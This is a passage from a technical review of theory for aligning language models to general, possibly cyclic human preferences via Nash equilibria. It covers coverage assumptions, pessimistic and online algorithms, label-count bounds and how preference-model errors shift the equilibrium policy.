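One change is to the payoff, which was the log-odds of winning, log(P*/(1 − P*)), in the first version and is the win probability itself in the current one. A guarantee on average log-odds does not guarantee a win rate, so only the current theorem bears directly on the promise of winning half the time. For example, a policy that wins 99% of the time on a fifth of the prompts and 30% of the time on the rest has positive average log-odds but a win rate of about 44%.

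The constant also improved, because β in the first version contained a factor that grew exponentially with the strongest preference in the class. If that preference was 99 to 1, the factor was about 200 and multiplied the required number of comparisons by about 40,000. The current β depends only on the size of the class and δ. The first version also returned a pair of policies and bounded their duality gap, while the current algorithm returns one policy and bounds its shortfall against the best rival.

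### How large the coverage coefficient might be

Ye and colleagues expect C to become extremely large for language models. They cite 2022 experiments by Bai and colleagues in which density ratios exceeded e²⁵, or about 72 billion. A density ratio is the probability of a response under one policy divided by its probability under another. If C were that large, the calculation above would give a requirement of about 15 quadrillion comparisons.

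Their own evidence is the KL divergence of 456.4 between two Gemma models, which corresponds to a typical density ratio of about e⁴⁵⁶, or 10¹⁹⁸. Over a 450-token response, that is a factor of only about e, or 2.7, per token, so two models can differ fairly little at each token and still almost never write the same response.

The e²⁵ figure indicates how far training can move a policy, and the Gemma figure how far away a rival can be. Both come from models released by 2024. Newer models that write longer answers should have larger density ratios, other things being equal, because the ratios multiply from token to token.

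Neither figure measures C, and large density ratios do not by themselves make C large. In the example where labellers compared responses A and C only with the baseline B, the pair A and C never appears in the data, so its density ratio is infinite. But if every candidate function makes win rates depend on differences in scores, with P(y ≻ y′) = 1/2 + s(y) − s(y′), then the error on A against C is the error on A against B minus the error on C against B. If half the data compare A with B and half compare C with B, the square of this error is at most four times the average squared error on the data, so C is at most 4.

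A neural preference model lies between this case and a table in which every entry is free. For the theorem to apply, the model class has to be rich enough to contain P*, including any cycles, but restricted enough that labels on common responses determine the predictions for rare ones. A developer can always satisfy either condition by giving up the other.

### Competing only with covered rivals

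Gupta, Fisch and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Preference Hacking in Policy Optimization with Pessimism*, see "no hope" of unilateral coverage when developers align language models with small preference datasets. They propose a weaker guarantee, in which the policy has to compete only with other policies that the data cover.

The motivating example from Gupta and colleagues has three responses and no KL penalty. Labellers always prefer A to B, and C never appears in the data. The pessimistic policy of Ye and colleagues produces A half the time and C half the time, because a rival might use either one. Gupta and colleagues regard this as a defect, since half of the policy's output is a response nobody knows anything about. They state that always answering A beats this policy with probability 1/2 + γ/2, where γ is A's true win rate over C, and that the pessimistic policy can therefore be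 arbitrarily bad.

That figure is too high because A ties with itself. The correct probability is 1/4 + γ/2, which never exceeds 75%. The remaining 25% is also the most any algorithm can guarantee against every rival when A's win rate over C is unknown. Mixing in C is therefore the best hedge for a developer who needs such a guarantee, but it is wasteful if the developer doesn't mind losing to C.

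Gupta and colleagues make the weaker promise precise by defining a covered set of policies. For any two policies in the set and any two plausible preference functions, the functions' average squared disagreement on response pairs from those policies is at most C times their average squared disagreement on the data. The analyst chooses C, whereas the coefficient of Ye and colleagues is a property of the problem. The set includes every policy that never makes a response more than √C times as probable as the data policy does, and it may include many others if the preference model generalises well. The algorithm maximises the worst case over only the plausible functions and covered rivals, and in the example it always answers A.

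For any covered rival π, their lemma states that

P*(restricted policy ≻ π) ≥ 1/2 − 2√(Cε)

where ε is the largest average disagreement between two plausible functions on pairs from the data policy. This is a bound on the plain win rate, so it needs the KL penalty to be absent or negligible. The square root makes it demanding. With C = 4 and an average disagreement of one percentage point, it guarantees a win rate of only 10%. Guaranteeing 45% requires an average disagreement of about 0.016 percentage points.

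Nobody can search over all plausible neural networks, so the practical algorithm, P3O, approximates the restricted problem by training two networks against each other. The policy takes gradient steps that raise its win rate against a moving average of its own past versions. The preference model takes steps that lower the policy's win rate, with a penalty for moving away from its original fit to the labelled data. It can therefore lower its scores for responses that the data do not support, but not for responses that the data do support. A parameter α can also mix the data policy into the opponent, which approximates the restriction to covered rivals.

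The lemma does not carry over to P3O, because the algorithm maximises an upper bound on the pessimistic objective and a guarantee would need a lower bound. In the language-model experiments, Gupta and colleagues also set α to zero because they judged the reference and data policies to be similar. The KL penalty still discourages rivals far from the data, but the experiments do not test the restriction itself.

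They trained a 770-million-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts, using a 3-billion-parameter preference model, and trained 8-billion-parameter models as helpful assistants. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, judged the results. One baseline was Nash-EMA, a plug-in method from Munos and colleagues that uses a preference model without pessimism. P3O's best checkpoint won 66% of its comparisons with Nash-EMA's on summaries, but Nash-EMA won 67% on helpfulness.

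Gupta and colleagues attribute the helpfulness result to the judge's preference for long answers. Responses from Nash-EMA were 40 to 50% longer than those from P3O, and more than half of them were in list form. When they instructed the judge to value concision as well as helpfulness, P3O did significantly better than Nash-EMA. This supports the claim that pessimism reduces exploitation of length and formatting, which a learned preference model can overvalue. It is weaker evidence about true win rates, because the winner depended on the judge's instructions.

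### Whether pessimism adds anything when coverage fails

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* argues that the KL penalty does not protect enough against errors in a reward model. These errors can grow with the density ratio between the trained policy and the data policy, but KL divergence depends on the logarithm of this ratio. The best policy under a KL penalty can therefore make some responses exponentially more probable than the reference policy does. Adding a penalty on the chi-squared divergence, which grows with the ratio itself, limits the increase to a factor of roughly η when rewards are between 0 and 1.

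In a small test on summaries, the difference was large. Direct preference optimisation fits the policy to the labels without a separate reward model. With a weak penalty, a policy trained this way won 14.7% of comparisons with a baseline after one pass through the data and 0.5% after four. The version with the chi-squared penalty stayed between 50% and 53%. With the standard penalty and one pass, the difference between the two methods was within the margin of error. GPT-4o judged these comparisons, and the training method assumed Bradley-Terry preferences, so the result does not show how an equilibrium policy would fare.

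KL divergence can also be too strict a constraint, since it doesn't measure whether the preference model is unreliable at a given distance. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) found good policies at a large KL divergence from the reference by training on a pessimistic reward model with no KL penalty. An ordinary reward model led to over-optimisation without the penalty. In Gupta and colleagues' summarisation experiments, a standard reward-based method produced inflated summaries even though it stayed closer to the reference than P3O did.

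These results favour pessimism in practice, but the plug-in view can reasonably be defended in theory. *Beyond Pessimism* proves its 1/n rate without using pessimism, provided unilateral coverage holds. If coverage fails, the lower bounds apply to every algorithm, so pessimism cannot restore a win rate of one half against every rival.

Pessimism can still reduce the loss. In the example with the baseline B, a plug-in solution relies on the model's extrapolated estimate of A's win rate over C. If it always answers A, it wins 50% against the strongest rival when the estimate is right and 25% when it is wrong. The pessimistic policy wins 37.5% in both cases. Gupta and colleagues saw the same trade-off in a three-response simulation. Restricted pessimism was safer when the rarely sampled response was poor, but when it was good, even a few labels could be enough for methods without pessimism to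 do well. The case for pessimism therefore depends on how often preference models extrapolate wrongly, and by how much.

A developer who could compute the pessimistic bound would also know how much of the guarantee the data support. The plug-in solution always has a guaranteed payoff of one half under P-hat, however poor the data are. In the example, the pessimistic calculation gives 37.5%, which is a valid lower bound as long as P* is in the plausible set. But P3O yields no such bound for neural networks, and the plausible set may not contain P* if the labellers do not represent the target population.

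## The case for collecting new comparisons during training

A developer who can collect new comparisons during training can fill gaps in the original dataset. In the earlier example, labellers never compared A with C, so A's win rate over C could be either 75% or 25%. Collecting 25 labels on that pair would nearly settle which is correct, because the majority would indicate the wrong value less than 1% of the time.

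In online training, the developer trains a policy, collects labels on its responses, refits the preference model and trains again. The simple argument for the plug-in solution requires P-hat to be accurate only on pairs that include one of that solution's responses, and the developer can sample those responses during online training. But the other response in each pair comes from a rival, which may be any policy. The theorems below differ mainly in how the second response is chosen.

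### Labels where the model is unsure

*Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (Wang, Liu and Jin, 2023) presents an early version of the idea for agents that act over many steps. It counts interactions with the environment separately from questions to human evaluators. When preferences come from scores, the learner keeps every reward function that fits the answers so far. If these functions roughly agree about a new episode, the learner uses their prediction. Otherwise, people compare the episode several times with one fixed baseline episode. The number of human comparisons then depends on the required accuracy and the complexity of the class of reward functions, but not on the number of training episodes the agent needs.

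A single baseline is enough only because scores determine every other comparison. For general preferences, Wang and colleagues reduce the search for the von Neumann winner to finding a Nash equilibrium in a two-player game with ordinary rewards, which existing algorithms can solve. Ye and colleagues object that this line of work updates the policy at every step, which is infeasible for a large language model. Their algorithm instead collects labels in T large batches of m comparisons each.

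In each round, the algorithm fits P-hat to all the labels so far and solves the KL-regularised game for it. The resulting plug-in solution is the "main agent", which supplies the first response in every pair. A second policy, the "enhancer", supplies the other. Its job is to find the match-up about which the data say least, so it maximises the ratio

Γ(π, π′) = max over P of |P(π ≻ π′) − P-hat(π ≻ π′)| / √(λ + S(P))

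Here π is the main agent, π′ is the enhancer, P ranges over the candidate preference functions, and λ is a small constant. S(P) is the sum, over all earlier rounds, of the average squared difference between P and P-hat on that round's pairs. The ratio is large when some candidate function matches P-hat on the existing labels but differs from it on the new match-up. In the example, A against C has a large ratio because the two possible functions match on all the data but differ by 50 percentage points on this pair.

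The theorem measures the difficulty of the problem by the eluder coefficient, which is the largest total of min(1, Γ²) that any sequence of T match-ups can produce. Roughly, it counts how often a model fitted to all the earlier match-ups can still predict a new one badly. If win rates are a linear function of k known features, the coefficient grows only like k log T. If every entry in a preference table can vary independently, earlier pairs give no information about a new one. A table for 1,000 responses has 499,500 pairs, and the coefficient is at least that large once there are enough rounds to visit them all. Online collection therefore replaces the assumption that the data cover the right pairs with an assumption that the preference model generalises between pairs.

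Ye and colleagues set T to at least twice the eluder coefficient and use batches of size

m = 18T · log(2T · class size/δ) / ε²

With probability at least 1 − δ, the main agent's policy π in at least one of the T rounds then satisfies J(π, π′) ≥ 1/2 − ε for every rival policy π′. The theorem assumes realisability and a finite class of preference functions, but does not require a coverage condition.

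In outline, the proof uses a round in which min(1, Γ²) is at most 1/2. Such a round exists because the total over all T rounds is at most T/2. The enhancer chose the match-up with the highest ratio, so no rival has a higher ratio in that round. Because P-hat is accurate on the data and the ratio is low, P-hat also accurately estimates the main agent's win rate against every rival. The simple argument for the plug-in solution then applies.

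Neither T nor m depends on η, so the developer can weaken the KL penalty as far as they like, which none of the fast offline theorems allows. As the penalty weakens, the guarantee approaches a plain win rate of 1/2 − ε.

### What the bound costs in labels

Suppose there are a million candidate functions, δ = 0.05, and the developer wants a payoff of at least 0.45 against every rival. If the eluder coefficient is 10, then T = 20 and each batch needs about 2.95 million labels, for a total of about 59 million, whatever the value of η. With an eluder coefficient of 100, the total rises to about 6.6 billion, because it grows roughly with the square of T.

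The pessimistic offline bound of Ye and colleagues requires about 215,000 × C labels under the same conditions, where C is the coverage coefficient. The online bound therefore requires fewer labels when C exceeds about 275. C would be far above that threshold if it were anywhere near the density ratios of e²⁵ that they cite, but a developer whose preference model generalises well might do better with a fixed dataset.

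The 59 million labels don't include those needed to decide which round produced the good policy. The algorithm decides this with a validation set, which only measures how a policy performs against the opponents in it, while the guarantee concerns the strongest possible opponent. The proof suggests instead choosing the round in which the enhancer's best ratio was lowest.

That rule depends on the enhancer finding the true maximum. The theorem assumes that it can search every policy with the same possible responses as the reference, and every candidate preference function, for the most uncertain match-up. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that this search has no closed-form solution for neural networks. The bound does not depend on coverage or η, partly because it counts only labels, and searching for a rare but informative response requires no labels.

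### Regret, and sampling without an enhancer

Later theorems measure an online algorithm by its regret. Let Δ(π) = 1/2 − min over π′ of J(π, π′), which is a policy's shortfall against its strongest rival. If the algorithm produces policies π₁ to π_T over T rounds, then

Regret(T) = Δ(π₁) + Δ(π₂) + … + Δ(π_T)

Some papers add up duality gaps instead, which doubles the total when both players use the same policy. Under either definition, regret depends on the quality of every policy used during training, which matters if users see responses from those policies while they supply the labels.

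The developer can turn regret into a guarantee for one final policy by picking one of the T policies at random for each response. Because the KL penalty is convex, this mixture's shortfall is at most Regret(T)/T. If the regret after 10,000 rounds is 500, the mixture has a payoff of at least 0.45 against any rival. The developer must store all 10,000 models to use it. If the developer instead keeps only one model, chosen at random, its shortfall is at most twice the average with probability at least 1/2.

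How fast regret grows therefore determines how many labels a given accuracy requires. If regret grows like √T, the average shortfall shrinks like 1/√T, and halving it takes four times as many rounds. If regret grows like log T, halving the shortfall takes slightly more than twice as many.

Wu and colleagues prove logarithmic regret for greedy sampling without an enhancer. In each round, their algorithm draws one response from the current plug-in solution and the other from the reference policy, collects a single label, and refits P-hat. As in their offline theorem, the KL penalty keeps both players' probabilities within a factor of e^η of the reference policy's, so moving from pairs of reference responses to pairs drawn from the players' policies multiplies the average squared error by at most e^(2η). The algorithm needs no enhancer because the reference policy already explores every response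 the players might give, to a degree that depends on η.

The regret bound is

Regret(T) ≤ 4η e^(3η) · (4η² e^(6η) + 1) · d · log(class size · T/δ)

where d is a version of the eluder coefficient defined on individual pairs of responses. The theorem in the main text gives the dependence on η as exp(η), but this explicit constant, from the appendix, grows like η³e^(9η).

With the same million functions, δ = 0.05, a target shortfall of 0.05 and d = 10, the bound requires about 970 million labels at η = 1 and about 82 trillion at η = 2. By Hoeffding's lemma, the untrained reference policy has a shortfall of at most η/8, so at η = 1 its payoff is already at least 0.375. The 970 million labels raise that guarantee only to 0.45.

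The offline theorem in the same paper requires only about 32 million labels at η = 1 if both responses in every pair come from the reference policy. On these bounds, a developer who uses the greedy algorithm gains nothing by collecting labels online. The result is better evidence that exploration is unnecessary when η is small than that online data can make the guarantee hold when η is large.

Simulations by Wu and colleagues, with labels drawn from a randomly generated preference function, support the same conclusion. At η = 1, greedy sampling had slightly higher regret than versions that chose the second response through a tournament, but the curves had a similar shape. There is little to find by exploring in this setting, because no candidate policy makes any action more than 2.7 times as probable as the reference policy does.

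### Rare responses and the need to explore

At larger values of η, sampling from the current policy can fail badly. Nan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, prove this for INPO, an algorithm that repeatedly samples from the current policy and takes a step towards the equilibrium. They construct a game in which, with probability at least 1 − δ, every policy in the first T rounds has a duality gap of at least some constant if

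4n(T + 1) ≤ δ · e^(η/4)

where n is the number of samples per round. At η = 125 and δ = 0.05, INPO can draw about 470 billion samples and still make no useful progress in this game.

The earlier example of G and H shows how such a failure can arise. At η = 125, the equilibrium multiplies the reference odds of G by e⁵⁰. Suppose the reference produces G with probability e⁻³¹, or about once in 30 trillion responses. The equilibrium policy then produces G almost always, but a learner that samples from the reference will probably never see it. Collecting more labels doesn't help until something makes the learner generate G.

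Nan and colleagues propose ENPO, an algorithm that adds an explorer policy. Like the enhancer, the explorer looks for responses on which the data leave the most room for disagreement. ENPO measures disagreement between the current policy and alternative policies by the log-probabilities they assign to responses, so it doesn't need to fit a preference model. It estimates each stored response's win rate against the current policy by comparing that response with fresh samples from the policy. A second term in the training loss keeps each update small by rewarding the new policy for giving high probability to the old policy's recent responses.

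The theorem assumes a finite class of policies that contains the reference policy and the Nash policy. The class must also contain the exact next update from every policy in it, except policies already very close to the equilibrium. This strong condition takes the place of realisability. The log-probabilities that any two policies in the class assign to the same response must differ by at most a constant times η.

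Under these assumptions, ENPO's regret grows like η²√T, apart from logarithms and a complexity measure similar to the eluder coefficient. This removes the exponential dependence on η, which is what Nan and colleagues mean by sample efficiency. But the algorithm re-estimates the win rate of every stored response in every round, so round t uses about t³ labels and T rounds use about T⁴/4. Reaching an average shortfall of ε takes a number of rounds proportional to η⁴/ε², so the number of labels grows like η¹⁶/ε⁸. At η = 125, η¹⁶ is about 4 × 10³³, while the e^(η/4) in the lower bound for INPO is only about 4 × 10¹³. With all constants ignored, ENPO's polynomial is smaller only when η exceeds about 380. Nan and colleagues did not try to optimise the batch size, and the upper bound may be far above the number of labels the algorithm needs.

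Two other algorithms have much better bounds, but they need exact solutions to harder optimisation problems. BENPO, also from Nan and colleagues, solves the learned game in each round and searches the possible responses to each prompt for the most uncertain one. Its regret is at most a constant times η · d · log(T · class size/δ), where d is again an eluder coefficient. *Achieving Logarithmic Regret in KL-Regularized Zero-Sum Markov Games* (Nayak, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar result for games whose payoffs are linear in k known features. Its algorithm, OMG, adds a bonus to the estimated payoffs of uncertain pairs. It then uses these raised payoffs to compute each player's best response to the other's current policy, and samples pairs from the best response and that policy. OMG learns from noisy payoffs, and a preference label can serve as one because its average is the win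 rate.

OMG's regret has two upper bounds, one that grows like ηk² log²T and one that grows like k√T regardless of η. The number of samples needed for a gap of ε is therefore the smaller of ηk²/ε and k²/ε², up to logarithms. The first is smaller only when η is below about 1/ε, or about 20 for a gap of 0.05, so it would not help at that gap with the value of 125 that Munos and colleagues used.

As in the offline case, the fast rate does not carry over to the plain win rate. The statistical shortfall scales as η/n, but adding the loss from the KL penalty gives a total that falls no faster than 1/√n, the rate that the enhancer algorithm achieves. In theory, online collection can therefore restore the win-rate guarantee, provided that the model class is right and the search for informative rivals is feasible.

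### Who supplies the labels

In all these theorems, P* is whatever process generates the labels. If people from the target population label every new batch, the guarantee applies to their preferences. In the published experiments on language models, another model supplies the labels, so the theorems could guarantee at most a win rate under that model.

| Study | How the theory chooses the second response | Labels during training | Judge of the result |
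|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues | enhancer policy | LLaMA3-8B preference model | the same model, and GPT-4 |
| Wu and colleagues | reference policy | simulated preference function | the same function |
| Nayak and colleagues | optimistic best response | no experiments | none |
| Nan and colleagues | explorer policy | Skywork reward model | GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4 Turbo |

Ye and colleagues trained Zephyr-SFT, a 7-billion-parameter model, for three rounds. Their preference model, built on LLaMA3-8B, both labelled the training pairs and served as the "ground-truth" judge. It preferred the online policy in 78% of comparisons with a policy trained offline by a similar method. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which GPT-4 compares responses with its own, the win rate rose from 9.4% to 17.7%. GPT-4 did not label the training data, so this is some evidence that the improvement was not specific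 to the preference model used in training.

These experiments are weaker evidence for the theorem because the enhancer did not select responses for uncertainty. It sampled four responses from the main agent and kept the winner of a small tournament, which finds good responses the policy already produces but not ones it almost never produces. Ye and colleagues say that the labelling function itself judged this tournament. If so, the online method received more preference information per prompt than the offline baseline, and some of its advantage may come from that extra information rather than from sampling the current policy.

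Nan and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for three rounds of 20,000 prompts with DENPO, a version of ENPO that needs less computation because it replaces the search for an explorer with an approximation. At the default step size, DENPO won 52.0% on AlpacaEval 2 with GPT-4o-mini as judge, slightly less than INPO's 53.7%. With a step eight times as large and a KL penalty a quarter as strong, DENPO reached 58.3%, while INPO fell to 30.2%, below the starting model's 34.8%. On the Arena-Hard benchmark, DENPO won 55.1% at its best setting and INPO won 50.8% at its best. Each figure is an average of three runs, with standard deviations of about two points on Arena-Hard.

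DENPO clearly tolerates larger steps, but it is harder to tell whether exploration is the reason, because DENPO also includes the stabilising term and the comparison changes both at once. INPO's default run also casts some doubt on the claim that exploration is the main obstacle. It used η = 400, at which the lower bound allows for a game where more than 10⁴¹ samples achieve nothing, yet three rounds raised its win rate from 34.8% to 53.7%. Either realistic prompts are much easier than the constructed game, or a win rate against one fixed opponent does not reveal rivals that would beat the policy.

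Another limitation is that the Skywork labeller gives each response a score, so preferences based on its scores cannot contain a cycle. The experiments therefore show how a game-based algorithm performs when a score would have been enough. They do not show how well it learns the intransitive preferences that motivated the game.

For questions about exploration or sample size, a model is a good stand-in for human labellers in these experiments, because it can label any number of pairs and researchers can measure win rates under it as precisely as they like. But the labelling model was also fitted to data, which for Ye and colleagues was a mixture of open-source preference datasets. When the new policy produces unfamiliar responses, this model must extrapolate just as P-hat would, and its fresh labels bring no new information about people. On the hard chat questions in RewardBench, a test of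 preference and reward models, the LLaMA3-8B preference model that Ye and colleagues report chose the designated better response only 65% of the time.

The reason for using a model is the number of labels required. The worked example above needs about 640 times as many comparisons as Munos and colleagues had for their summarisation model, even though it assumes a class of only a million functions.

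## How errors in the preference model change the equilibrium

The number of labels a developer needs depends on the goal. Recovering the Nash policy itself, with every response at its correct probability, is much harder than finding a policy with a high true win rate, because an error in P-hat can move the plug-in solution far from the Nash policy while lowering its win rate very little.

### A cycle with narrow margins

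Suppose labellers prefer A to B by a margin a, B to C by a margin b, and C to A by a margin c. A margin is the amount by which the win rate exceeds one half, so a = 0.02 means that A wins 52% of its comparisons with B. In the plain game, the Nash policy mixes all three responses and ties with each of them:

- against A: c·p_C − a·p_B = 0
- against B: a·p_A − b·p_C = 0
- against C: b·p_B − c·p_A = 0

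The solution is p_A : p_B : p_C = b : c : a, so each response's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. If A's margin over B grows, A becomes a more attractive choice for the rival, so the policy must choose C, which beats A, more often.

When all three margins are 0.02, the Nash policy gives each response a third of the time. Suppose that noisy labels reverse the preference between A and C in P-hat, so that A beats both alternatives. The plug-in solution then always produces A. The changes in the three probabilities add up to 2/3 + 1/3 + 1/3 = 4/3, where the largest possible total is 2. Yet the policy still wins 48% of its true comparisons with C, its strongest opponent, which is two percentage points below the 50% that the Nash policy guarantees. With margins of 0.001, the probabilities would change just as much, but the policy would lose only 0.1 percentage points.

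Errors that leave every majority intact have milder effects. If the developer estimates a as 0.03, b as 0.01 and c correctly as 0.02, the plug-in solution produces A a sixth of the time, B a third and C half, and it wins at least 49.3% of the time against any rival. If the true margins were 1/6, as in the first table of this reference, errors of the same size would barely change the mixture. How far the policy moves depends on the size of the errors relative to the margins, but the uniform-error bound on the lost win rate depends only on the size of the errors.

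Narrow margins are risky because they are close to ties. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), a survey, notes that the plain game has a single equilibrium for almost every table of margins but can have several when there are ties. If every pair is tied, every policy is an equilibrium, and the slightest error determines which one the developer gets. *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty* (Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "fragile consensus" problem.

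Hoeffding's inequality gives the number of labels needed to avoid such reversals. The chance that an estimate from n labels is off by t or more is at most 2e^(−2nt²), so limiting that chance to 5% for t = 0.02 takes about 4,600 labels. The inequality is conservative, and a normal approximation that counts only errors in the wrong direction gives about 1,700. At 4,600 labels per pair, the 92,820 comparisons that Munos and colleagues used for their summarisation model would cover only 20 pairs of responses.

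### How the KL penalty steadies the policy

The KL penalty makes the policy respond gradually to errors in the preference model. Suppose the reference policy gives A, B and C equal probability. In the true game, where all margins are 0.02, the regularised equilibrium is uniform for every η. In the learned game, P-hat wrongly has A beating C by 0.02, and solving the softmax equation for the equilibrium gives the policies below.

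| | A | B | C | Total change from uniform | Lowest true win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| η = 10 | 38% | 33% | 29% | 0.09 | 49.9% |
| η = 125 | 86% | 8% | 6% | 1.05 | 48.4% |
| No penalty | 100% | 0% | 0% | 1.33 | 48.0% |

At η = 10, the false majority has little effect. At η = 125, the value Munos and colleagues chose, the policy makes most of the jump. The stability lemma of Zhang and colleagues bounds the total change at 0.13 for η = 10 and 1.67 for η = 125.

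The penalty that steadies the policy also makes it respond less to correct information. If A really did beat C by 0.02, the policy at η = 10 would be the same, and a rival that always answered A would beat it 51.2% of the time.

### False cycles and erased cycles

Noise can also create a cycle where none exists. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each with a true probability of 0.52. The Nash policy always produces A. If label noise leads P-hat to estimate that C beats A with probability 0.52, while the other two estimates are correct, P-hat contains a cycle and the plug-in solution mixes the three responses equally. That mixture wins 48.7% of the time against A.

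False cycles are common among responses of similar quality. If three responses are equally good and separate labellers judge each pair, each majority is equally likely to favour either response. Two of the eight possible outcomes are cycles, so a quarter of datasets contain one. With n responses, the probability of at least one cycle is 1 − n!/2^(n(n−1)/2), which is 88% for five responses and almost 100% for ten.

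Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, quote the same formula from Blin (1973) for a different case, in which a very large group of labellers each rank all the responses at random. The formula gives too high a figure in that case because the comparisons are not independent. Someone who ranks A above B is also more likely to rank A above C. The correct figure for three responses is about 9%.

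Liu, Long and colleagues prove that in a small group of at least three labellers, the probability of a cycle approaches one exponentially fast as the number of responses grows. They conclude that reward models cannot represent human preferences. But the theorem assumes that each labeller is equally likely to hold any ranking, so every pair splits evenly in the population the labellers come from. If P* describes that population, it equals 1/2 everywhere, and every cycle in the theorem comes from sampling. The cycles are real only if those few labellers are the whole target population.

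A simulation in the same paper is more informative about real cycles. It drew the population's shares of the six possible rankings of three responses at random, and about 6% of the draws produced a cycle.

A Bradley-Terry model, by contrast, cannot represent cycles, so it never produces a false one but misses every true one. Liu, Long and colleagues prove that a score can reproduce all the majority preferences if and only if they contain no cycle. They also prove that any cycle among more than three responses implies a cycle among three, so a developer can detect cycles by checking only triples.

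When a developer fits scores to a cycle anyway, the result depends on how often each pair appears in the data. In the table where each response beats the next by two to one, equal numbers of comparisons give equal scores. If the data contain twice as many comparisons of A with B as of either other pair, A gets the highest score because its wins over B outweigh its losses to C. The fitted model then predicts that A beats C 53% of the time, but the true rate is 33%. The plug-in solution always produces A, so it loses two-thirds of its comparisons with C.

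Fitted scores can rank the wrong response first even when the preferences contain no cycle. In an example from Liu, Long and colleagues, two labellers rank three responses A, B, C and three others rank them C, A, B. C beats both A and B by three votes to two, but A gets the highest score because all five labellers prefer it to B. A policy that always produces A wins only 40% of comparisons against C.

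False cycles do less harm than erased ones. Noise can reverse a majority only if the estimation error exceeds the true margin, and collecting more labels reduces that error. An erased cycle can have margins of any size, and the harm from erasing it doesn't shrink as the dataset grows.

### When the equilibrium mixes responses

Liu, Long and colleagues also show that, assuming no exact ties, the Nash policy of the plain game mixes responses exactly when no single response beats every other by majority. A cycle among some of the responses is not enough to make it mix. In one of their examples, A beats B 51% of the time, B beats C 51%, and C beats A 54%, but a fourth response, D, beats A, B and C with win rates of 53%, 52% and 51%, so the Nash policy always produces D.

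That conclusion depends on D's narrowest majority, its 51% win rate against C. If P-hat puts that rate at 49%, no response beats all the others, and the plug-in solution becomes C half the time and B and D a quarter each. The two-point error cuts D from 100% to 25% of the output, although the policy still wins 49% of the time against D, the response that does best against it.

The more rivals a majority winner has, the more likely noise is to reverse at least one of its majorities. Suppose a response beats 50 others, each with a win rate of 52%, and separate labellers give each of these pairs 1,700 labels. Each majority comes out right about 95% of the time, but all 50 come out right in only about 8% of datasets. In the other 92%, the plug-in solution produces other responses at least some of the time. Raising the chance that all 50 are right to 95% takes up to about 8,600 labels per pair.

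Liu, Long and colleagues value mixing because it keeps some responses that only a minority prefers, whereas a policy that maximises a score always gives the same response. This is an advantage when the mixture reflects P*. But label noise produces mixtures too, so a developer can't infer from a mixed plug-in solution that people's preferences are cyclic. Noise can also remove a minority's response, as in the first example, where the plug-in solution excluded B and C.

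### What survives when only the majorities are right

Some properties of the Nash policy require P-hat to get only the direction of each majority right. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, study games whose payoff is a transformed win rate, Ψ(P*), and treat a learned preference model as one such transformation. They prove that the game always selects a majority winner, when one exists, if and only if

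Ψ(t) ≥ Ψ(1/2) for t ≥ 1/2, and Ψ(t) < Ψ(1/2) for t < 1/2

A preference model that turns a true 60% into 95% or 51% meets this condition.

A single function Ψ cannot describe every estimation error, because two pairs with the same true win rate can have different errors. The proof still covers that case, since it uses only the direction of each comparison involving the winner. The model can be wrong about every pair of losing responses without affecting the result, as long as it gives 1/2 when it compares a response with itself.

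When there is no majority winner, the natural replacement is the Smith set, the smallest group of responses whose members all beat everything outside it. The Nash policy of the plain game produces only responses from this set. Suppose a policy sometimes produces responses outside the set. A rival that copies the policy but keeps only its responses from the set ties with those responses and beats the rest, so the policy is not an equilibrium. A policy that never produces responses from the set loses to any member of it, so it is not an equilibrium either.

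This argument needs the rival to tie with itself, which holds only if P-hat is complementary. Shi and colleagues prove that, for continuous Ψ, complementarity is also necessary. Suppose A, B and C form a cycle, and each beats D. Within the cycle, P-hat gives the first response in a pair 0.6 if it is the better one and 0.2 if it is the worse. When D is compared with any of the others, P-hat gives the first response 0.45 if it is D and 0.55 if it is not. P-hat gets every majority right, but the policy with the best worst case under P-hat always produces D, which loses to all three. Against an even mixture of A, B and C, D scores 0.45, while A scores (0.5 + 0.6 + 0.2)/3, or about 0.43. Shi and colleagues point out that several preference models in use, including that of Munos and colleagues, do not guarantee complementarity. Averaging over the two orders restores it.

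The probabilities within the Smith set depend on the sizes of the margins, and so does the win-rate guarantee. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015) mentions a variant of the game that replaces every margin with its sign. A developer could use it to ignore errors in the sizes, but the solution would lose the win-rate guarantee under P*. For example, if A beats B by 0.3, while B beats C and C beats A by 0.02 each, the sign-only solution is an even mixture of the three and wins only 40.7% of the time against A. The true Nash policy produces C 88% of the time.

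### Errors that more labels do not remove

So far the errors have come from too few labels or from a model that cannot represent cycles. Labellers also make mistakes, and the effect on the equilibrium depends on whether the error rate is the same for every pair.

Suppose each labeller records the wrong choice with probability ρ, whatever the pair. The win rate in the data is then

(1 − ρ)·P* + ρ·(1 − P*) = 1/2 + (1 − 2ρ)·(P* − 1/2)

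If a fraction ρ of labels is flipped, every margin shrinks by the factor 1 − 2ρ. Scaling all the margins of a game does not change its equilibrium, so without KL regularisation the Nash policy stays the same at any flip rate below one half. In the KL-regularised game, the exponent contains η times the win rate, so the flips have the same effect as reducing η to η(1 − 2ρ). With 20% of labels flipped, η = 125 is effectively 75. The number of labels needed to find the right majorities grows as 1/(1 − 2ρ)², so at ρ = 0.2 the earlier figure of 4,600 becomes about 12,800.

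Labellers may make more mistakes when the better response appears second. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) shows that the developer can make this noise uniform by randomly swapping the two responses and reversing the label whenever they are swapped. If labellers err 10% of the time when the better response comes first and 30% when it comes second, randomising the order gives a flip rate of 20% on every pair.

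A developer who knows ρ can undo the shrinkage. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a version of direct preference optimisation that subtracts the expected contribution of flipped labels and divides by 1 − 2ρ. Applying the same correction in the preference game restores the intended η but multiplies the sampling error by 1/(1 − 2ρ). A wrong guess for ρ does little harm because it only rescales the margins.

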